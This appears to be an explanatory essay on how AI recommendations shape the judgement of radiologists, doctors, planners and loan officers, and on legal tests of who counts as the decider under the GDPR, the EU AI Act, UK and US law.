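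An AI's score may influence a radiologist's own judgement of a scan. Suppose a radiologist reads the same 100 scans twice, some months apart, and researchers attach a low AI score to every scan the first time and a high score the second. The radiologist recalls 10 women the first time, and the same 10 plus another 12 the second. The high score probably changed the decision in those 12 cases, yet the radiologist might well be able to justify each recall by pointing to a faint shadow on the scan. In ordinary work, each scan has one score and one reading, so nobody could tell which decisions the score had changed.

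A doctor who signs an AI-drafted plan, as in Google's g-AMIE study, can refuse it, because the patient receives nothing until the doctor sends it. The doctor would also have stopped or changed a plan that seemed wrong. But a doctor who signs without reading meets both criteria too, since they concern only what the doctor could have done. Asking for the doctor's reasons is a better way to find out whether they thought about the patient. However, most doctors could repeat the reasons in the draft, and working out their own would take up much of the time the draft saves.

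A planner who accepts an AI's order can easily repeat its written reasoning to a manager. In the stock-ordering benchmark, for example, a language model ordered 210 strap tops because it had worked out that several shipments were lost. But it is hard to know whether the planner would have rejected a bad order with equally fluent reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu, one of the researchers, explains that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that an AI's displayed reasoning can encourage people to defer to it.

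Asking the planner what would have led them to reject the order may therefore reveal more. A planner who answers "a delivery note showing that the shipments had arrived" has at least understood the argument well enough to know what would show it was wrong.

Refusing orders is also hard for a planner. A planner with 2,000 products and a 40-hour week has 72 seconds for each product. They could refuse any one order, but they wouldn't have time to investigate and replace most of them.

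| | Difference | Reasons | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist who sees the score first | Yes, but the score may have shaped the judgement | Yes, from the image | Yes, though a missed cancer that the AI had flagged would be hard to defend |
| Doctor who signs a drafted plan | Yes, even if the doctor never read it | Perhaps only the AI's | Yes, at the cost of more time |
| Planner who accepts a reasoned order | Yes, for any one order | Yes, but perhaps only the AI's | For some orders, but not for most |

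### Where the criteria come apart

An experienced radiologist may recall a woman for more tests because something about her scan looks wrong, without being able to say what. That is still the radiologist's judgement, so a person can make a judgement without being able to state reasons for it. A junior doctor who agrees with an AI's diagnosis for excellent reasons has also made a judgement, but hasn't decided the case if the hospital would follow the AI's diagnosis whatever the doctor thought.

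A formal right to refuse can also be of little use. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that an expert who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing may seem less risky. Smaller obstacles matter too. In the supplier-credit experiment, a slider made it easier to depart from the recommended limit.

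People may rarely refuse an AI's recommendations because they agree with them, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that people can't refuse. It would be more useful to know how long a refusal takes, whether a manager has to approve it, and what happens to someone whose refusal turns out badly.

If a person could have changed the outcome and refused the machine's recommendation, they had control over the decision. Their reasons for the decision are evidence that they used that control. A decision seems fully a person's own only if they had control and used it. By that standard, a doctor who signs off on a recommendation without reading it has made a decision, and may deserve blame for the result, but hasn't judged the case.

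These criteria assess the role of a person's judgement in the decision. They can't show whether an AI has changed the judgement itself, as the score may have done for the radiologist.

### Physicians and a mistaken AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would stop believing an AI when outcomes contradicted it. They recruited people online who said they worked as doctors and analysed answers from 223 of them across two experiments. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

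The classification was wrong in both experiments. In one, the treatment worked equally well for everyone, and in the other it did nothing for anyone. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Treatment works | Treatment does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
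| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the AI look right. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the other group. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

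That excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment, where patients recovered equally often with or without treatment. The physicians left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, which should have been enough to show that most people recovered anyway. They still rated the treatment 47 for that group.

These physicians would have met all three criteria. They chose every treatment themselves, could have ignored the AI, and could have cited their own experience as a reason. Yet their beliefs about the treatment followed an AI classification even though their own experience contradicted it.

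The effect may not be specific to AI. Neither experiment had a group that saw the same labels from another source, and Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public in a study that did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI. The physicians knew nothing else about the patients, and nobody told them whether anyone had tested the AI. If they assumed it had learned from thousands of patients, giving it more weight than 60 cases was reasonable. In practice, doctors know much more about their patients but rarely see results this quickly or clearly.

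### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

If working with an AI changes how people judge, the effect might persist when the AI is absent. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such an effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in about the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

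| | Examinations | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were very experienced and had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and become less focused without it.

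The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre reaction, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

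The last row of the table is another reason for caution. Detection with the AI on was lower than before the AI arrived, although randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises it. Busier clinics or a different mix of patients may have reduced detection every day, or the doctors may have become less careful even with the AI's help. Centres that had no AI in the same months would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study didn't include any.

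The fall may also matter less to patients than it seems, because the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with reliable help spotting growths may shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring.

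Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics. That seems right. The study gives good reason to run a proper trial, but it doesn't establish that AI makes doctors worse.

If a trial did confirm the effect, it would complicate comparisons between a person alone and a person with AI. In the months after the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas about three percentage points more often with it than without it. Even with it, their detection rate was three points lower than before it arrived. A hospital that measured its doctors' unaided performance only after introducing an AI could mistake a decline in that performance for a benefit of the AI.

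### Judgements that drift towards the AI

The laboratory evidence for lasting influence is stronger. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers chose "sad" 65% of the time. The answers were inconsistent from one set to the next, so the network could predict them better by using people's slight bias towards "sad".

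A new group answered each question, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they answered "sad" almost exactly half of the time. By the last block of trials, 61% of their first answers were "sad". They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had picked up its bias from earlier sets.

People who saw another person's answers instead did not drift this way, partly because the other people were less biased than the network. Beliefs about the source also mattered, since people who thought the network was a person drifted less, to 55%.

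An accurate AI can improve people's judgement in the same way. In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased algorithm, which overstated the figure by about 25 points, pushed their estimates up by about two points. Participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, but the two had equal influence by Glickman and Sharot's measures.

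Two points is a small shift, and a radiologist with years of training may be harder to sway than someone judging dots for the first time. The face experiment also stopped before completing the loop, which would have required training another network on the new group's more biased answers. A delivery company whose planner learns from drivers' overrides could complete such a loop unintentionally if its plans had already influenced the drivers' preferences.

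A common safeguard is to record a doctor's answer before showing them the AI's. This keeps the AI's view of that patient from influencing the doctor's first judgement, but it can't remove the influence of the AI's answers about previous patients. To identify that influence, a hospital would need a record of how its doctors judged similar cases before they began to use the AI.

### An extended mind

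One response to such mixing is to deny that the AI was ever outside the person's mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can include things beyond the skull. *Extended active inference* quotes their parity principle, which says that if part of the world does something we would readily call thinking "were it done in the head", it is part of the person's thinking. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with memory loss who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them. *Attuning to the World* explains that, on this view, whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind depends on its role in guiding his behaviour, not on its location.

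According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI, arguing that an AI system can in principle be part of a person's thinking and that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", a set of critical habits that stop such systems from degrading their minds. In earlier work quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark held that the living organism remains the core of an extended mind. If that is right, the mind of a doctor who thinks with an AI extends to include the AI, but the doctor is still the one thinking, and the diagnosis is still the doctor's.

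This doesn't fit the clinical cases very well. Clark and Chalmers required a person to endorse the resource automatically, as Otto does when he reads an address without checking it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that people shouldn't treat a language model's output that way, so a model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". Oddly, the condition would also give a doctor who signs every plan without reading it a better claim to the AI as part of their mind than a colleague who checks each one.

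Another, older objection is that a thing can constantly influence a person's thinking without being part of it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) notes that philosophers such as Adams, Aizawa and Rupert have disputed this boundary since the early responses to Clark and Chalmers. Experiments in medicine or lending are unlikely to settle the dispute, because both sides can accept the same results.

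### System 0

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (2024), Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues propose that AI now forms a System 0, an artificial layer that shapes the information the other two systems work on. Google's AI summaries, for example, select and organise information before the reader thinks about it. An AI score that a radiologist sees before the scan might work similarly.

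In *Before You Think*, Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal that an AI can become part of a person's thinking. They say this happens by degrees, through habitual use, trust and adaptation to that person, and that not all AI has reached this point. One sign is that people experience the AI's output as their own. The paper cites research in which people who used AI suggestions for emails found it hard to tell the suggested wording from what they had meant to write. Ganapini and colleagues also warn of "cognitive colonization", in which an AI brings its designers' aims into a person's thinking unnoticed. A loan officer who uses a model built to maximise profit might come to assess risk as the model does, and consider this ordinary professional judgement.

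Some people think AI is not so different from earlier tools. In *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, published in Communications of the ACM, the researcher Jara-Ettinger says that people have feared the loss of critical thinking with every advance, and that "it hasn't quite happened".

System 0 usefully describes when the AI influences a decision. A score shown before the radiologist reads the scan can affect where they look, while one shown afterwards can only change a view they have already formed. But an outside influence could do the same, so this doesn't show that the AI is part of the radiologist's mind.

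### Relying on a source

A simpler view is that a person who accepts an AI's answer is relying on a source rather than judging the matter. A patient who believes a doctor's diagnosis may have judged the doctor competent, but hasn't diagnosed the disease. Ganapini and colleagues themselves say that adopting an AI's answer without checking it is ordinary deference of this kind.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes a strict version of deference, the pre-emption thesis, which holds that a trusted authority's view replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence. A doctor who defers to an AI in this way judges the AI but not the patient's case. The doctor would still be judging the case if they treated the AI's answer as one piece of evidence among several.

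*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) explains the distinction philosophers Craig and Fricker draw between a mere source, such as a thermometer, and an informant. We can check a thermometer for accuracy. With an informant, we can also ask questions and consider whether they are sincere and in a position to know. A bare score from an AI is like a thermometer reading. A language model's ability to answer questions encourages people to treat it as an informant, so deferring to it may feel more like a discussion between colleagues.

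If an AI is much better than a doctor at some diagnosis, accepting its answer is often the best thing the doctor can do for the patient. But it would be more honest to note in the medical record that the doctor relied on the AI than to present the diagnosis as the doctor's own.

### Synergy and the joint process

Ferrario and colleagues ask when a third party, such as a patient, should accept the result of a shared decision, setting aside whose judgement it is. They build on a theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. Here the process is the person and the AI working together under fixed rules. Past synergy, meaning that the two together did better than either would have alone, is evidence that the process is reliable.

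Synergy has been called "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it is evidence that a process is reliable but doesn't make it reliable. A team that always copied a perfect AI would be perfectly reliable, even though it could never outperform the AI. Patients would also need to know that performance holds up when the software changes and that someone monitors the errors.

This is a good account of what a patient should believe, but it doesn't show that two judgements have merged. Synergy can occur without merging, as in the share-price forecasts, which usually achieved it although the analysts and the AI judged separately. Judgements can also merge without any benefit, as when the 223 physicians absorbed the AI's worthless classification into their own beliefs.

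### Which boundaries are fading

The boundary is fading in that it can be hard to tell what the person and the AI each contributed to a decision. This happens whenever the person sees the AI's answer before forming their own, so it depends largely on how the process is designed. In the London screening study, for example, the first reader and the AI gave separate opinions, so the researchers could trace what happened to each.

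There is also good experimental evidence that an AI can change how people judge later cases, and that people may underestimate its influence. It is much less certain whether this happens to experienced professionals over years of work. The Polish study is the most direct evidence from real patients, but it has serious weaknesses. Hospitals could learn more by having doctors judge some cases without AI from the beginning, and comparing these doctors with colleagues who haven't yet started using it.

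Every result here makes equal sense if the AI is a separate source with a strong influence on the person, so the evidence doesn't show that the two become a single judge. Treating the AI as a separate source is also more useful in practice, because it keeps open the question of whether the person should have trusted it. That question is easy to overlook once the AI counts as part of the person's own mind.

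## Who counts as the decider in law

Even when a person and an AI work closely together, anyone who wants to challenge their decision needs to know who made it. The leading European case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the court papers call OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay.

OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself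 a decision.

### When a score is a decision

The answer depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

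The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, holds that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges checked three conditions. There must be a decision, which they interpreted broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, which was clear because software had produced the score. It must also affect the person significantly, and for this the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused applicants with low scores "in almost all cases".

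The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand this kind of explanation from SCHUFA, because it would not have made a decision. The bank could not give her one either, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Treating the score as a decision makes the company that has the information responsible for explaining it. According to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the credit agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

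The ruling also makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law on credit scoring provides one.

### How much human involvement is enough

A bank employee who signs each refusal isn't necessarily the decider in law. The judges asked whether the score was solely automated, so the employee matters only as evidence of how far the bank relies on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* also concludes that human involvement made no difference where people followed the score in almost every case.

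Human involvement could make a difference at either the credit agency or the lender. Someone at the agency could assess each applicant before it issued a score, though this would be impractical if it scores millions of people. Or the lender's staff could rely more on other information. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to each of two banks. The first bank refuses 990 of them. The second checks their income, calls some of them and refuses 600. The score plays a determining role at the first bank but probably not at the second, although the judges didn't set a threshold.

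A credit agency's legal position therefore depends mainly on how lenders behave (MediaLaws, *The Schufa ruling*). The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so the same score could be a decision at one bank and only information at another.

This test is a sensible way to stop a bank from calling an automated decision human just because a clerk was involved. But how often staff agree with a score is an imperfect measure of how much they rely on it. The first bank's staff might have investigated all 1,000 applicants and found good reasons to refuse 990. The test could also encourage lenders to override scores more often, whether or not doing so improves decisions. The Chinese loan officers, for example, often reduced the lender's profit by changing the AI's terms.

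That lender runs its own model, so no separate scorer could count as the decider. In a similar case, a European court would ask whether the officer's decision was solely automated. The answer would presumably be no if officers interviewed applicants and changed the terms, but it might be yes if an officer copied every recommendation.

Article 22 may change, though the SCHUFA ruling stands until a reform passes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of several digital laws that would have stopped framing the article as a prohibition with exceptions. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that human intervention could become a formality. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position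 on October 21, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that final negotiations must wait until the European Parliament has agreed on its own position.

### What the scorer has to explain

In a second case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU then had to decide what that information should include.

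The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of its ruling. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to the judgment as quoted by the privacy blog datenschutz-notizen. A complex formula isn't enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be.

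For example, a customer might learn that they would have passed if they had lived at their address for three years instead of one. If the company has the wrong moving date, the customer now knows what to correct. But the explanation wouldn't show whether length of residence reliably predicts who pays their phone bill, so a customer with accurate records might still have little basis for a challenge.

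MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests, rather than refuse on its own. This rule would have helped OQ, whom SCHUFA had refused on trade-secret grounds.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

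The GDPR restricts decisions in which no person takes part. The EU's AI Act instead requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
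- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These requirements are reasonable, but Article 14 mentions only one of the two main errors, automation bias. It leaves out under-weighting, which did more damage in many of the clinical studies. A hospital could give its doctors every ability on the list and still get worse diagnoses than the AI would produce alone. Warning doctors about automation bias could make this worse if they responded by rejecting more of the AI's correct answers.

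*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI and neglects how a system's design and the setting where people use it can cause automation bias. For example, an overworked radiologist may know about automation bias but still have no time to question a score.

Compliance is also hard to check, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains. An inspector can easily see whether a system has a stop button, but not whether a doctor is aware of a bias. The inspector could test overseers on past cases with known answers, including some that the AI got wrong, and count how many of the AI's mistakes they catch and how many of its correct answers they reject.

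The Act covers some of the systems in healthcare, finance and logistics but not others:

| System | Does Article 14 cover it? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scores for individuals | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device | Yes, but the Commission may limit the requirements | August 2, 2028 |
| Delivery software that assigns tasks according to workers' behaviour or traits | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
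| Credit scores for companies | No | |
| Software that only chooses boxes or stock levels | No | |

The Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The requirements for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

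The amendment also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 and several other requirements for medical devices if the law on those devices already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where this applies. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital could therefore use an older AI mammogram reader for years without the system ever having to meet the requirements.

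### British and American tests

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes credit scoring. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

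A doctor who signs a plan without reading it would probably fail the British test. A bank employee who investigates every low score would probably pass, even after agreeing with 99% of them, because the test concerns what the employee does. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the same rate of agreement might be evidence that the score was the real decision. The British test seems fairer to people who agree with a machine for good reasons, but it is harder for outsiders to apply, because a bank's records show what its staff decided more clearly than how much they thought about it.

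Whether a person or software counts as the decider also matters less in the UK. A British lender may generally let software decide alone if it tells applicants it is doing so and lets them comment, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device if those professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, so AI systems that read mammograms and X-rays count as devices however much control the radiologist has. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance to let some software recommend a single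 option where only one is clinically appropriate.

The exemption assumes that doctors who can see an AI's reasons can judge them, so a system could meet the legal test by giving a persuasive argument for a bad recommendation.

American credit law largely doesn't depend on who made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. These rules apply equally to decisions by a loan officer, a model or both. OQ would have had a right to reasons from the lender without first proving that anything was automated. But federal law gives rejected applicants no general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

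### What jurors think of a radiologist who disagreed

These laws determine what organisations must do before and after a decision. If a patient is harmed, a court may also have to decide whether the doctor was negligent, and the doctor's disagreement with an AI can become evidence.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested how this might affect jurors. They had 1,334 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and randomly varied what participants learned about an AI. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

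| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and rarely makes this error | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but often raises false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged a radiologist who missed a problem considerably more harshly when an AI had found it than when no AI was used, by about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI had also missed it, this helped the radiologist little, and the small differences from using no AI could be chance. Telling participants the AI's error rate clearly helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case, but the effect was smaller in the cancer case and could also be chance.

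The London arbitrators were nearly always right to dismiss the AI's marks, but a jury would hear only about a woman who turned out to have cancer. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to recall women whenever the AI flags something, since a needless recall is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer.

Participants read a short description and answered alone, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. In a real trial, a defence lawyer could also present the AI's false-alarm rate in much more detail. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of real verdicts. But the researchers assigned the versions at random, so the differences in results between versions are good evidence that an AI's answer can change how people judge a doctor.

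### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a system fails, people often blame the nearest person, who had little control over it. This human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots responded wrongly. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that automation had also left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, and then suddenly returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

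The jury experiment doesn't test this claim, because only the radiologist was on trial and participants couldn't assign blame to the hospital or the AI's maker. The radiologist had also looked at the scan and could have reached a different conclusion. Elish's concern applies more clearly to someone who has to approve hundreds of AI-drafted plans a day. If a plan is badly wrong, that person's signature makes them easy to blame, although the employer chose the workload.

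The AI Act places its duties on the companies that make and use AI, so it doesn't fine individual overseers. A hospital could still try to blame the doctor it appointed to oversee the AI. New EU product liability rules make it easier to pursue the maker by explicitly treating software as a product. A patient injured by defective diagnostic software can claim compensation without proving negligence. The rules apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. They don't cover purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help someone who was denied a loan because of a faulty score.

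### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the system goes into use.

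The g-AMIE study shows why such evidence matters, because having a doctor approve every message didn't improve the diagnoses, even though it sounds like a strong safeguard. But Green's first point is too pessimistic as a general rule, since the endoscopists in the colorectal study were usually right to override their AI. Whether people can oversee a system depends on the task and the system, which is a good reason to require a test in each case.

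The best reply to Elish and Green is that people can appeal to a named person. Without one, a rejected applicant may end up like OQ, with a scoring company that says it didn't decide and a lender that can't explain the score. A person can consider facts the system never had, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, and change the result.

This is a strong argument for having someone hear appeals, but that person doesn't have to be the one who approved the original decision. A lender could let software make the first decision and pay fewer people to reconsider contested cases, with enough time and authority to reverse them. Those reviewers should probably form a view before they see the software's reasons, or they may just repeat its mistake.

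Compensation doesn't require a named individual either. In Utah's prescription pilot, a patient can seek compensation from the company although no doctor approved the renewal. It seems fairest to make the organisation that chose the system pay when the system fails, and to hold individuals responsible only for what they had the time, information and authority to change.

Appeals also help only people who know that something went wrong. A rejected borrower finds out immediately, but a woman may not learn for three years that an AI and a radiologist both missed her cancer. She can't appeal until then, so the hospital has to look for such mistakes itself.
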